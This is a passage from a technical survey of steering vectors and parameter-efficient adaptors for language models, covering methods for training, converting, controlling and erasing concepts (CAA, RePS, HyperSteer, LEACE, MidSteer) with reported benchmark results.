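The largest reported gain from this joint training is 3.8 points, which matches the result for BoolQ on Llama 3.2 1B, where the combination scored 88.5%, LoRA at rank 8 scored 84.7%, and the adaptor alone scored 86.2%. But the combination has many more parameters than either part. LoRA at rank 16, slightly larger than the combination, scored 88.4% on the same test. Over all nine pairs of model and task, the combination beat rank-16 LoRA five times, tied once and lost three times. Most of the differences were under a point, though one of the losses, on Winogrande, was 5 points. So far, the extra expressive power has brought little measurable benefit over making LoRA bigger.

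### One vector per layer

Much smaller adaptors can also match full fine-tuning on some tasks. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, added one trainable vector at the end of every layer and froze everything else. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the vectors make up 0.0016% of the parameters. The model wrote several solutions to each maths problem, and reinforcement learning made the correct ones more likely. The table compares the vectors with full fine-tuning under the same kind of training, using average accuracy (%) on six maths benchmarks.

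| Model | Untrained | One vector per layer | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |

The vectors stayed within a point of full fine-tuning on six of the seven models. On the other, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, they recovered about 70% of the gain. The main results compare the vectors with LoRA only on size, not accuracy.

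The 32 vectors probably bring out abilities the model already had, since they are unlikely to hold much new mathematics. Sinii and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this kind of training mainly amplifies existing behaviour. If so, we learn more from the result about how little this training needs to change than about what steering could do for a task the model can't yet perform.

### Which layers?

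Many steering methods act at a single layer, usually chosen by trying several. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025), which uses steering vectors to reduce social bias in question answering, tunes both the layer and the steering strength.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a follow-up to the bias-only experiments, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector at one layer at a time in Qwen2.5 Math 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A vector at most single layers improved the score, but none did as well as vectors at every layer. In the Qwen model, which has 28 layers (numbered from 0), full fine-tuning scored 43.8% and vectors at every layer scored 42.9%. The best single layers, 14 and 16, reached about 40%, while layer 0 reached 35.1% and the last layer 29.4%. The untrained model, sampled the same way, scored 14.3%.

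The middle layers worked best, as in most steering experiments, but scores did not change smoothly from layer to layer. Layers 23 and 24 scored only about 21%, while layer 22 reached 35.5% and layer 25 reached 38.2%. The researchers traced the low scores to the way these layers' vectors pass through the rescaling step at the start of layer 25. An engineer who tried only layer 23 might wrongly conclude that steering doesn't work on this model.

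Vectors trained at different layers also improve accuracy in different ways. A vector added at an early layer changes direction as it moves through the network. By the time it reaches a later layer, it is almost at right angles to the vector trained there, so it doesn't work by turning into that vector. The last layer's vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the prompt raised the original model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from that vector.

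A vector inserted one layer earlier worked mostly through the MLP of the final block. When it was instead added to the residual stream after that block's attention, so that attention never received it, it kept over half of its gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama. A vector trained at this later point from the start did as well as the original. This site differs from "before the MLP" in the opening table because here the skip connection also carries the vector forward.

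Vectors trained on one model can also improve a closely related one. Vectors trained on Qwen2.5 1.5B gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of the improvement it got from vectors trained on that version itself. But vectors from Qwen2.5 Math 7B made Qwen2.5 7B Instruct worse at maths.

### Which tokens?

Changing a model's weights affects every token it processes, so an adaptor meant to imitate a weight change should normally act on every token too. Applying the adaptor only to the prompt takes less compute, but it can then influence the generated text only when later tokens attend to the prompt's altered activations.

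How well steering works depends on the layer. No attention follows the last block, so changing a token's hidden state there affects only the prediction of the next token. For the final prompt token, that prediction is the first token of the answer. Changing the hidden state of any earlier prompt token at that point has no effect on the answer.

Steering every token can also hurt performance. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the last-layer vector mostly promoted the opening word "Step". When the model always chose its most likely token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest this is because the vector keeps pushing the same way at every later token, where it no longer helps.

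### Converting LoRA into steering vectors

The experiments so far compare adaptors and weight changes that researchers trained separately. Converting a weight change that already works into a vector tests equivalence more directly. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) do this with LoRA in *First-Order Steering*. They want to combine behaviours, because merging several LoRA modifications usually works better than adding several steering vectors.

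They multiply each LoRA change by a strength s and calculate how fast the hidden state at a chosen layer starts to change as s rises from zero. This gives a vector of d rates of change, one for each number in the hidden state. The vector differs from prompt to prompt, so they average it over many prompts and use the average as a steering vector, with s as its strength.

The method makes two approximations, and the paper gives a bound on the error of each. The first treats the effect of LoRA as a straight line in s. Suppose one number in the hidden state is really 1 + 2s + 0.5s². The method keeps only the slope at zero, which is 2. At s = 0.1 it predicts 1.2 instead of 1.205, but at s = 1 it predicts 3 instead of 3.5. In general, if H is a bound on the curvature, summed over all the numbers in the hidden state, the error is at most

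½ H s²

The second error comes from using one vector for all prompts. If the slope is 2 on one prompt and 4 on another, the average of 3 is wrong for both. The mean squared error from averaging is at most

L²Q² / 2

where L is the largest distance between any two inputs in the dataset and Q is the fastest rate at which the slopes change with the input. The method should therefore work well when the effect of LoRA is nearly linear and nearly the same for every input. Kunda and colleagues also developed HeRD-Merging, a way of combining LoRA changes that tries to keep both errors small.

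They tested three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and pompous, archaic language. For each style, they trained LoRA on about 10,000 examples written by GPT-5.5. They then asked for every combination of the three styles and used classifiers to check whether each requested style appeared. To choose a single layer for steering, they calculated

S = |μ₊ − μ₋|² / (Var₊ + Var₋)

at every layer and took the highest value. Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average hidden states with and without the style, and the variances measure the spread around them. This avoids generating text at every layer, but it finds the layer where a style is easiest to detect, which need not be the best place to change it.

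At one layer, the converted vectors produced the requested style 46.4% of the time on average. The average was 30.3% for Linear-AcT, the best existing steering method overall, and 27.4% for difference in means. Most of the lead came from Qwen2.5-VL 3B, where the converted vectors scored 64.7% and the best competing method scored 25.4%. The lead was 3.3 points on Mistral 7B and 0.7 points on Gemma 4 E2B.

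The comparison with the modified weights themselves is less flattering. The table shows how often the requested styles appeared (%), using HeRD-Merging throughout.

| Model | Modified weights | Vectors at every layer | Vector at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 92.4 | 81.2 | 64.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.9 | 35.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 68.5 | 34.3 | 32.0 |

The conversion preserved most of the effect on Qwen but lost about half or more of it on Mistral and Gemma. On Mistral, steering at every layer was worse than steering at one. The use of analogies fell most. On Mistral, replacing modified weights with vectors at every layer reduced it from 76% to 0.3% of the answers that called for analogies. On Gemma, it fell from 61.5% to 0.3%.

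A plausible reason is that a good analogy depends on the question, and averaging over prompts removes that dependence. Bullet points look much the same whatever the topic, and on Mistral they still appeared in 64.7% of cases. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen with vectors at every layer still produced analogies 66% of the time.

Steering may still have been able to produce these styles on Mistral and Gemma, even though the conversions were poor. Kunda and colleagues used a formula to derive their vectors from weight changes, whereas the bias-only experiments trained all the vectors together on the task itself. Joint training adjusts each vector to the others, so together they can produce the behaviour in a different way from LoRA, even where no fixed vector could reproduce what LoRA does inside the model.

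## How is what users want turned into an adaptor?

An adaptor can be trained from contrasting examples, sample answers, pairs of better and worse answers, or written requests. Each of these has its own training procedure, which optimises a number that is only a proxy for what the user wants. Researchers have also trained adaptors on the hidden states of a prompted model and on documents derived from a constitution, a written account of how a model should behave.

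### Averaging the differences between examples

Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), needs no gradient descent. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applied it to models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, in these steps:

1. Collect pairs of texts, one that shows the behaviour (such as refusing a harmful request) and one that shows the opposite.
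2. Run the frozen model on each text and save the last token's hidden state at every layer. Thanks to attention, this state can contain information about everything before it.
3. At each layer, subtract the state without the behaviour from the state with it, and average over the pairs.
4. Try adding the resulting vector at each layer in turn.

With n pairs, the vector at a given layer is the difference in means:

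v = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

The average is the best single summary of the differences in one precise sense. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i, and let u be any candidate vector. The total squared error of u is

Σ |dᵢ − u|² = Σ |dᵢ − v|² + n|v − u|²

The cross term is zero because the deviations dᵢ − v add up to zero. The first term on the right doesn't depend on u, and the second is zero only when u = v. For example, if two differences are 1 and 3, their average of 2 gives a total squared error of 2, while a guess of 1.5 gives 2.5.

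However, this error measures the distance between hidden states and doesn't account for what the model writes. The examples may differ most along a direction that later layers hardly use.

CAA averages over hundreds of varied pairs to reduce noise, whereas Turner and colleagues used one. If the accidental differences are independent from pair to pair, averaging 400 pairs shrinks them by a factor of 20, but an accidental difference that occurs in every pair doesn't shrink. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that CAA also doesn't account for how much of the behaviour is already present, so the same strength can produce different results on different prompts.

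### Training on sample answers

Gradient training works from the output instead. Someone, usually another language model, writes answers that show the wanted behaviour. Gradient descent then adjusts the adaptor until the frozen model would be likely to write them too. For an instruction x and an answer with tokens y₁ to yₖ, the loss is

−Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

with the adaptor switched on. If the adaptor raises the probability of one token from 0.1 to 0.4, that token's share of the loss falls from 2.3 to 0.9.

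Much of the recent evidence comes from AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether an adaptor can bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions. Each concept comes with 72 sample answers by GPT-4o mini. A language model gives each steered answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one bad grade lowers it sharply. For example, grades of 2, 2 and 0.5 give a score of 1.0.

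In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that at layer 20, difference in means scored 0.18 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.32 on Gemma 2 9B, while vectors trained on the sample answers scored 0.57 and 0.79. Optimising the output evidently works much better than minimising squared error between hidden states.

The weakness of this signal is that it makes everything about the sample answers more likely, including their tone and length. The samples also don't show what to avoid. Bao and colleagues note that AxBench's training answers show how to include the concept, but not how to balance that against following the instruction.

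### Training on better and worse answers

Preference training adds a rejected answer, y⁻, to each chosen one, y⁺. BiPO, a method from 2024, adapted a standard technique for fine-tuning on preferences (DPO) to steering vectors. It compares the steered model's probabilities, p_v, with the original model's, p:

Δ = log [p_v(y⁺) / p(y⁺)] − log [p_v(y⁻) / p(y⁻)]

loss = −log σ(αβΔ)

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. Training draws the strength α at random between −1 and 1. When α is negative, the adaptor subtracts the vector and the two answers swap roles, so the same vector is trained both to add the behaviour and to remove it.

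In Wu and colleagues' tests, BiPO vectors scored only about 0.2 on AxBench. They suspect that the comparison with the original model holds the adaptor back, because that model would almost never mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. Their own method, RePS (Reference-free Preference Steering), uses

Δ⁺ = (β⁺ / |y⁺|) log p_v(y⁺) − (1 / |y⁻|) log p_v(y⁻)

Here |y| is the length of an answer in tokens. The original model now appears only in the weight β⁺, which is the larger of 1 and log p(y⁻) − log p(y⁺). Suppose both answers have 10 tokens and the original model gives them log-probabilities of −40 (rejected) and −45 (chosen), so β⁺ is 5. Raising the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 then increases Δ⁺ by 1, while lowering the rejected answer's by 2 increases it by only 0.2. Training therefore concentrates more on making the chosen answer likely when the original model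 gives it a much lower probability than the rejected one.

For the opposite direction, RePS doesn't subtract the vector. It removes whatever part of the hidden state already points along v:

h′ = h − [ReLU(h · v) / |v|²] v

It then computes a corresponding score, Δ⁻, with the original answer as the chosen one. The full loss is −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻). The table shows AxBench scores for steering vectors trained in each of the three ways.

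| Model and layer | BiPO | Sample answers only | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.199 | 0.663 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.173 | 0.568 | 0.606 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.217 | 0.788 | 0.892 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 0.179 | 0.580 | 0.624 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | not tested | 1.219 | 1.230 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | not tested | 1.228 | 1.269 |

The Gemma 3 tests allowed much longer answers, so their scores aren't comparable with the others. RePS leads clearly on the small models but barely on the larger ones. Wu and colleagues think a more thorough search for good training settings helped every method there. They also describe RePS as consistently better than training on sample answers, but it lost two of six comparisons when it was used to train LoReFT instead of a vector. Preference training is probably worthwhile when rejected answers are easy to get,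 as they are here, where a language model writes both the preferred and the rejected answers.

### Training without labelled answers

All these methods need somebody, or some model, to write or judge answers. Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, tries to reduce the human contribution to two words. Template sentences begin "You are honest" or "You are dishonest" and continue with the same question, and the text stops before the model replies. The two hidden states are about 95% identical. Let d be the difference between them, and let δ₊ and δ₋ be the changes in that difference when the adaptor runs at strengths +1 and −1. The core of the loss is

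cos(δ₊, d) · cos(δ₋, d)

This is at its minimum, −1, when one setting widens the gap between the honest and dishonest states and the other narrows it. Two constraints keep the output usable. One limits how much the next-token probabilities can change, allowing larger changes where the model is already uncertain. The other requires the two settings to shift the output in opposite directions from the unmodified model's output. The module rotates and rescales parts of existing weight matrices, so it is closer to an unmerged LoRA than to a steering vector, although its strength is still adjustable.

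Swapping the two settings doesn't change the product of cosines, so training can't determine which one is honest. Clark identifies the honest setting afterwards with a small validation set, so the method still needs a few labels.

Clark trained on 800 pairs and tested on 1,360 moral dilemmas in which honesty competes with other values, such as loyalty. On Gemma 3 1B, the adaptor changed 29.9% of the answers that depended on honesty, with 1.9% changing in the wrong direction. Telling the model "You are honest" or "You are dishonest" changed 10%, and a vector computed by simple arithmetic changed none. Clark did not compare the adaptor with more carefully written prompts. Results varied considerably with the random starting values, and the method barely affected Llama 3.1 8B.

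Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, don't even name a behaviour. They take a single prompt and search for a vector at an early layer that changes a later layer as much as possible. In simplified form, they maximise

Σₜ |hₜ(v) − hₜ(0)|², with |v| = R

where hₜ(v) is token t's hidden state at the later layer when v has been added at the earlier one. Each random starting point can lead to a different vector. In most of their examples an intermediate length R gave fluent but different text, while random vectors of that length mostly produced rewordings or no change.

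One vector, found with a single arithmetic prompt, made Qwen 1.8B work through problems step by step and raised its accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11% to 63%. The same search, applied to low-rank changes in an MLP's output weights, found an adaptor that made the model reason about maths in Portuguese. Such finds are rare, and of 32 vectors trained together on a 14-billion-parameter model, most only reworded the usual answer. What the user wants matters only at the end, when someone reads the outputs and picks an adaptor, so the method is better suited to exploring a model than to producing a requested behaviour.

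### From a written request to a vector

Each new user request would normally need a new training run. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a second network that turns a request, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", into a steering vector. This network starts as a copy of the steered model without its later layers. It processes the request, attends to the steered model's hidden states on the user's prompt, and outputs one vector, which therefore depends on both the request and the prompt. Training uses about 16,000 requests from AxBench and minimises the loss on sample answers.

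On requests outside its training set, HyperSteer scored 0.61 with Gemma 2 2B and 0.93 with Gemma 2 9B. RePS vectors, trained separately for each concept, scored 0.61 and 0.89 at the same layer, though on a different set of concepts. Without access to the user's prompt, HyperSteer's scores fell to 0.37 and 0.63. Prompting scored somewhat higher than HyperSteer on the unseen requests (0.76 and 1.09), but HyperSteer matched it on requests from the training set.

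The number of training requests strongly affects the score, and each equal gain required multiplying the data. The requests are machine-written descriptions of features found inside Gemma models, and may be very different from what people would type. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) also describes a newer method, FLAS, whose network outputs a velocity field, which gives the direction and speed at which each possible hidden state should move to express the request.

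*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) uses one fixed LoRA for every request instead of generating new adaptors. The LoRA has rank 16, applies to the attention matrices of every layer, and is trained with DPO on up to 165,000 preference pairs covering thousands of concepts. The user types what they want into the prompt, under the heading "Steering Direction". In effect, this is a model fine-tuned to follow a certain kind of prompt more closely. On all six models tested, it scored higher on AxBench than prompting the original model did, by 0.06 to 0.65.

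### Choosing the strength

Most of these procedures produce a direction but don't set how strongly to apply it. For each concept in AxBench, researchers generate answers to ten instructions at several strengths, pick the strength that scores best on five of the instructions, and report its score on the other five.

The strength used in training also affects the scores. Vectors trained on sample answers at a fixed strength of 1 scored 0.07 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.02 on Gemma 2 9B. Wu and colleagues drew the strength at random during training, so that the vector had to work across a range of strengths, and scored 0.66 and 0.79. When Bao and colleagues trained the strength together with the vector, the scores rose to 0.74 and 0.82. With a preference loss like that of RePS, joint training raised or lowered the scores by less than 0.04, so its main benefit there is removing the need to search for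 a strength.

The same researchers also trained vectors that act on only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, and not on the model's answer. The table compares these with vectors that act on every token. Both kinds use joint training and the preference loss. For the maths problems, the model had to solve questions from a short version of GSM8K while the vector pushed it toward an unrelated concept.

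| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench, every token | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| AxBench, four prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| Maths, no steering (%) | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Maths, every token (%) | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Maths, four prompt tokens (%) | 50.3 | 66.8 | 79.2 |

Steering every token left the models almost unable to do maths, whereas the prompt-only vectors preserved most of their ability. Part of the remaining loss comes from the task itself, since asking for the concept in the prompt also reduced accuracy, to 61.0%, 88.6% and 93.4%.

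On the Gemma models, the prompt-only vectors may have done less damage partly because they steered less. On the maths prompts, which were about 1,000 tokens long, they got lower steering scores than the ordinary vectors on Gemma (0.39 against 0.70 on the 2B model) but higher ones on Qwen (1.08 against 0.90). The four-token setting came from experiments with much shorter prompts, averaging 13 to 21 tokens, where the vector was applied to between a fifth and a third of each prompt.

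Steering more of the prompt's tokens didn't help. On Qwen, steering four tokens split between the two ends of the prompt scored 1.16, eight scored 1.13, and the whole prompt scored 0.88, because the concept then crowded out the instruction. An engineer also can't just restrict an ordinary vector to the prompt, since the best directions for the two uses differ.

### Letting users set the strength

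A developer can let the user choose the steering strength instead of searching for the best one. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) from Google and the University of Toronto built vectors for preferences such as budget versus luxury and touristy versus hipster. GPT-4o wrote 50 to 80 examples for each side. The researchers trained a linear classifier at each layer to tell the two sides apart, and used its coefficients as the vector. Usable strengths ran from −30 to 30 on Gemma 2 9B but from −10 to 10 on Qwen2.5 7B, so the interfaces converted them to a common scale from −100 to 100.

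There were three interfaces:

- Select has a slider that the user can move at any time.
- Calibrate shows pairs of answers before the conversation starts. The first pair uses strengths of −100 and 100. If the user slightly prefers the second answer, the next pair uses 0 and 100, and so on for two or three rounds.
- Learn estimates from each message how dissatisfied the user is and in which direction, and adjusts the strength accordingly.

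Fourteen people used all three and a chatbot without steering, for up to five minutes each. The tasks were buying a present, planning a holiday, choosing a restaurant and finding recipes. Participants rated their preferences beforehand, and the researchers measured how well the chatbots' replies matched those ratings.

| | Select | Calibrate | Learn | No steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of replies with stated preference | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
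| Correlation of replies with steering strength | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.40 | |
| Strength on the correct side of zero | 86% | 86% | 57% | |
| Average error in strength (scale of −100 to 100) | 27.8 | 41.4 | 50.1 | |
| Participants who rated it their favourite | 6 | 3 | 5 | |

The replies in the Calibrate column matched people's preferences best, but they had almost no relation to the steering strength. The steering can therefore explain little of the match, and the participants' own follow-up messages may explain more. For example, one man ended up with a budget setting of −75 and then kept asking for diamonds and designer brands.

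Bo and colleagues conclude that people preferred some form of steerable chatbot, because each person's favourite of the three steerable versions got better ratings than the ordinary chatbot. But the highest of three ratings will tend to beat a single rating even if people rate at random. When each version was compared with the ordinary chatbot separately, only Calibrate gave significantly higher satisfaction. Participants also always used the ordinary chatbot first, while they were still learning the task.

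The interviews are more informative than the ratings. People who liked the slider valued direct control and not having to repeat themselves, but one said that a chatbot may interpret a word like "luxury" differently from the user. Calibrate avoids this problem by showing examples. One participant compared it to an eye test, though another found it "a little bit overwhelming". Some found Learn the most natural, but one felt judged when it inferred a preference she didn't have. Participants generally wanted to see what the chatbot had inferred and be able to correct it. Many also said their preferences during a task had differed from the ones they had reported, so the study's measure of what users want was uncertain.

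### When the adaptor learns something else

The effect of a slider labelled "adults" depends on the examples used to build its vector. Bo and colleagues print ten of the examples for the adult end of their age preference, and eight involve alcohol or a bar. The examples for the other end include zoos, playgrounds and ice cream. A vector built from this contrast probably encodes nightlife as well as age. The study used it to recommend recipes, but nobody tested whether it added alcoholic drinks to them.

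More data of the same kind won't help, because averaging keeps any difference the pairs share. Suppose the first number in a toy hidden state tracks honesty and the second tracks brevity, and three honest-minus-dishonest differences are (1.2, 0.9), (0.8, 1.0) and (1.0, 1.1). Their average is (1, 1), which pushes the model toward brevity as strongly as toward honesty. A thousand more pairs with short honest answers would give about the same vector. Brevity would cancel out only if the honest answer were the longer one in about half the pairs.

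Preference training has the same problem. In the data that Jafari and colleagues used for their Llama and Qwen models, chosen answers average 352 characters and rejected ones 652, so a model can reduce the loss by writing less. There are also only 142 different rejected answers, each paired with about 1,550 concepts on average, so a model could learn to avoid those texts. The researchers didn't test for either shortcut. Neither can fully explain the results, because the answers contained the requested concept more often on all six models. RePS divides by length, which stops the loss from favouring short answers merely because they have fewer tokens to add up, but it doesn't remove a difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers.

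Clark measured unintended changes with control questions about arithmetic and arbitrary preferences, such as a favourite colour. On Gemma 3 1B, the honesty adaptor changed 47% of those answers, a larger share than it changed on honesty questions. On a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, changing the adaptor's strength from −1 to +1 moved the log-odds by 0.8 on honesty, 1.0 on correct arithmetic and 1.6 on an arbitrary preference. The adaptor had learned something broader than honesty, but the tests don't show what.

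The best-documented example of an adaptor using a shortcut is Sinii and colleagues' last-layer maths vector. Adding "To" to the prompt gave most of the same benefit. This shortcut happened to help, but researchers could check for harmful ones in the same way. They would guess the shortcut, produce it without the adaptor, and measure how much of the adaptor's effect this reproduces.

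## How does an adaptor move away from an unwanted concept and preserve the rest?

An adaptor that suppresses a concept must reduce the concept's presence in the hidden state while changing the rest of the state as little as possible. These goals conflict whenever the concept overlaps with something worth keeping.

Suppose the unwanted concept has the direction (1, 0), politeness has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the hidden state is (2, 1). The dot products give readings of 2 for the unwanted concept and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 for politeness. Changing the hidden state's first coordinate to zero gives (0, 1), which removes the unwanted concept but also lowers the politeness reading to 0.8. This loss of 1.2 is the amount removed, 2, times the overlap between the directions, 0.6.

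An adaptor could remove the concept and keep politeness at 2.0 by also raising the second number to 2.5. But then the hidden state moves a distance of 2.5 instead of 2, and anything else that depends on the second number changes too. In general, if the overlap is c, protecting one other concept multiplies the smallest possible change by

1 / √(1 − c²)

This is 1.25 for an overlap of 0.6 and about 7 for an overlap of 0.99. If the two directions are identical, no edit can move away from one and preserve the other. So a designer has to decide whether "everything else" means the whole hidden state or a list of particular properties.

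### Subtracting and projecting

A steering vector subtracts the same amount from every token. Projection measures how much of the concept each token contains and subtracts exactly that:

h′ = h − (u · h) u

where u is the concept's direction, with length one. The table applies both to three hidden states, with the politeness reading after each result.

| Hidden state | Subtract (2, 0) | Project out (1, 0) |
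|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), politeness 2.0 | (0, 1), politeness 0.8 | (0, 1), politeness 0.8 |
| (0.5, 1), politeness 1.1 | (−1.5, 1), politeness −0.1 | (0, 1), politeness 0.8 |
| (4, 1), politeness 3.2 | (2, 1), politeness 2.0 | (0, 1), politeness 0.8 |

Subtracting the same vector from every token's state leaves the differences between states unchanged, so it removes no information, and a classifier can detect the concept as well as before once its threshold is shifted. Subtraction can still change behaviour because the model's later layers keep their old thresholds. Projecting out a direction u does remove information, because it deletes each state's component along u. If u points along the difference between the mean states with and without the concept, the two means are the same afterwards.

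### The smallest edit that erases a concept

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues worked out what it takes to hide a concept from every linear classifier, and which edit does it with the least change. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, contains a proof that these conditions are equivalent:

- The average hidden state is the same with and without the concept.
- No number in the hidden state has any covariance with the concept.
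- No linear classifier predicts the concept better than a constant guess, when a convex loss (such as the usual log loss) measures the errors.

A linear classifier can do no better than a constant prediction when the groups have the same average hidden state. Replacing every hidden state with its group's average leaves the classifier's average score in each group unchanged, because the score is linear, and cannot raise its loss, because the loss is convex. When the averages are equal, this replacement makes every input identical, so the classifier gives them all the same score. A linear classifier can do better if the averages differ, because tilting the best constant classifier slightly along the difference lowers the log loss.

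Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE is the one with the smallest mean squared change among all affine edits, which multiply the hidden state by a matrix and add a constant:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average hidden state. W is a "whitening" matrix, which rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction. P projects onto the directions that covary with the concept after this rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept that is either present or absent, and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula simplifies to

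h′ = h − v · [vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [vᵀΣ⁻¹v]

where v is the difference in means. So LEACE moves each state along the same line as ordinary projection does, but it measures the amount differently, taking account of how the numbers in the hidden state vary together.

An example in the paper's appendix has four hidden states. In each, the first number is unrelated to the concept, and the second is the first plus 1 if the concept is present, or the first minus 1 if it is absent.

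| Concept | Original | Projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Absent | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Present | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Absent | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both edits make the concept unreadable, but projection discards the whole second number, while LEACE rebuilds its harmless part from the first. The mean squared change is 2 for projection and 1 for LEACE. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved that projection is optimal when the data are already standardised, with an average of zero, equal variances and no correlations. A real model's hidden states aren't guaranteed to meet these conditions.

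The difference shows up in language models too. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the input of every layer, then measured how many bits per byte the model needed to predict text. LLaMA 7B went from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method based on ordinary projection, which is worse than the 2.90 it would get by guessing from token frequencies alone. Erasing random directions left the figure at 0.69. The older method also leaves out the correction for the average, so the choice of projection doesn't explain all of its extra damage.

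LEACE's edit can lengthen a hidden state, and at certain layers of some models the states grew until the calculation failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending LEACE with an ordinary projection, which never lengthens a state.

LEACE also treats "the rest" as a whole and doesn't protect any particular property. SPLINCE, a later method, erases the concept while preserving the covariance between the hidden states and a chosen task. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives both methods from one framework, in which SPLINCE has the extra constraint of preserving this covariance.

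### What erasure leaves behind

The theorem covers only convex losses, and accuracy is not one. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1, 1, 1 and −3 on four honest examples, and −1, −1, −1 and 3 on four deceptive ones. Both averages are zero, so LEACE changes nothing, yet the rule "positive means honest" is right on six of the eight examples. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, a common score for how well a classifier ranks examples.

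Nonlinear traces can be stronger still. If the number is 0 on every honest example and −2 or 2 equally often on deceptive ones, the averages are again equal, but the absolute value, which an MLP can easily compute, separates the groups perfectly. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every possible nonlinear reader without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data arose.

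Women and men can have the same average overall but different averages within each profession. Among nurses, women might average 1 and men −1 along some direction, with the reverse among surgeons. If all four groups are the same size, women and men both average 0 overall, but anyone who knows a person's profession can still infer their gender from the value along that direction.

This may explain a result from Belrose and colleagues, who removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Before the removal, a classifier trained to identify each person's profession did so unequally well for men and women, with a typical gap of 0.198. Removing gender reduced the gap to 0.084 and lowered accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of the improvement.

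Later layers can also restore a concept that was erased at an earlier one. Attention can bring it back from tokens that the adaptor didn't change, and an MLP can compute it again from other information. To erase part of speech throughout the network, the researchers therefore fitted LEACE at the first layer, passed the edited states to the second, fitted it again there, and continued layer by layer. Fitting all the layers on the unedited model could fail, because each edit changes what the later layers receive.

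### Replacing a concept instead of erasing it

Users often want to replace the unwanted concept with another, such as abuse with help. A simple approach reflects the hidden state by subtracting twice the component that projection would remove. This swaps the concept with its opposite, so it could also turn a helpful hidden state into a toxic one. Gaintseva and colleagues derive the least-change version of this swap, called LEACE-Switch, which has the same drawback. Their main method, MidSteer, works in only one direction. It requires the edited hidden states to covary with the unwanted concept exactly as the original states covaried with its replacement. Among all affine edits that meet this requirement, it picks the one with the smallest mean squared change.

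The solution is simplest to read in whitened coordinates, with the average subtracted. Let c₁ and c₂ be the covariances of the hidden state x with the source and the target. Then

x′ = x + β (c₂ − c₁)(c₁ · x) / |c₁|²

The adaptor measures the source concept in x, removes that amount, and adds the same amount of the target. The strength β is normally 1. With c₁ = (1, 0) and c₂ = (0, 1), the state (2, 1) becomes (0, 3), while (0, 1), which contains only the target, stays the same. A reflection that swaps the two concepts would instead turn (0, 1) into (1, 0). If the target covaries with nothing, c₂ is zero and MidSteer reduces to LEACE. If the source can't be detected linearly at the chosen layer, c₁ is zero and the method doesn't apply.

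The one-way property held in tests on an image generator. All the methods turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. When the prompt already asked for a motorcycle, the score for how well the image showed one stayed at 70.7 with MidSteer but fell to 53.3 with LEACE-Switch.

The most relevant test on language models steered the attention output of every layer in Llama 2 7B Chat, an old model, to try to switch toxicity to helpfulness. The table gives results at the highest strength, 5.

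| | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts (0 to 10) | Similarity to original answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
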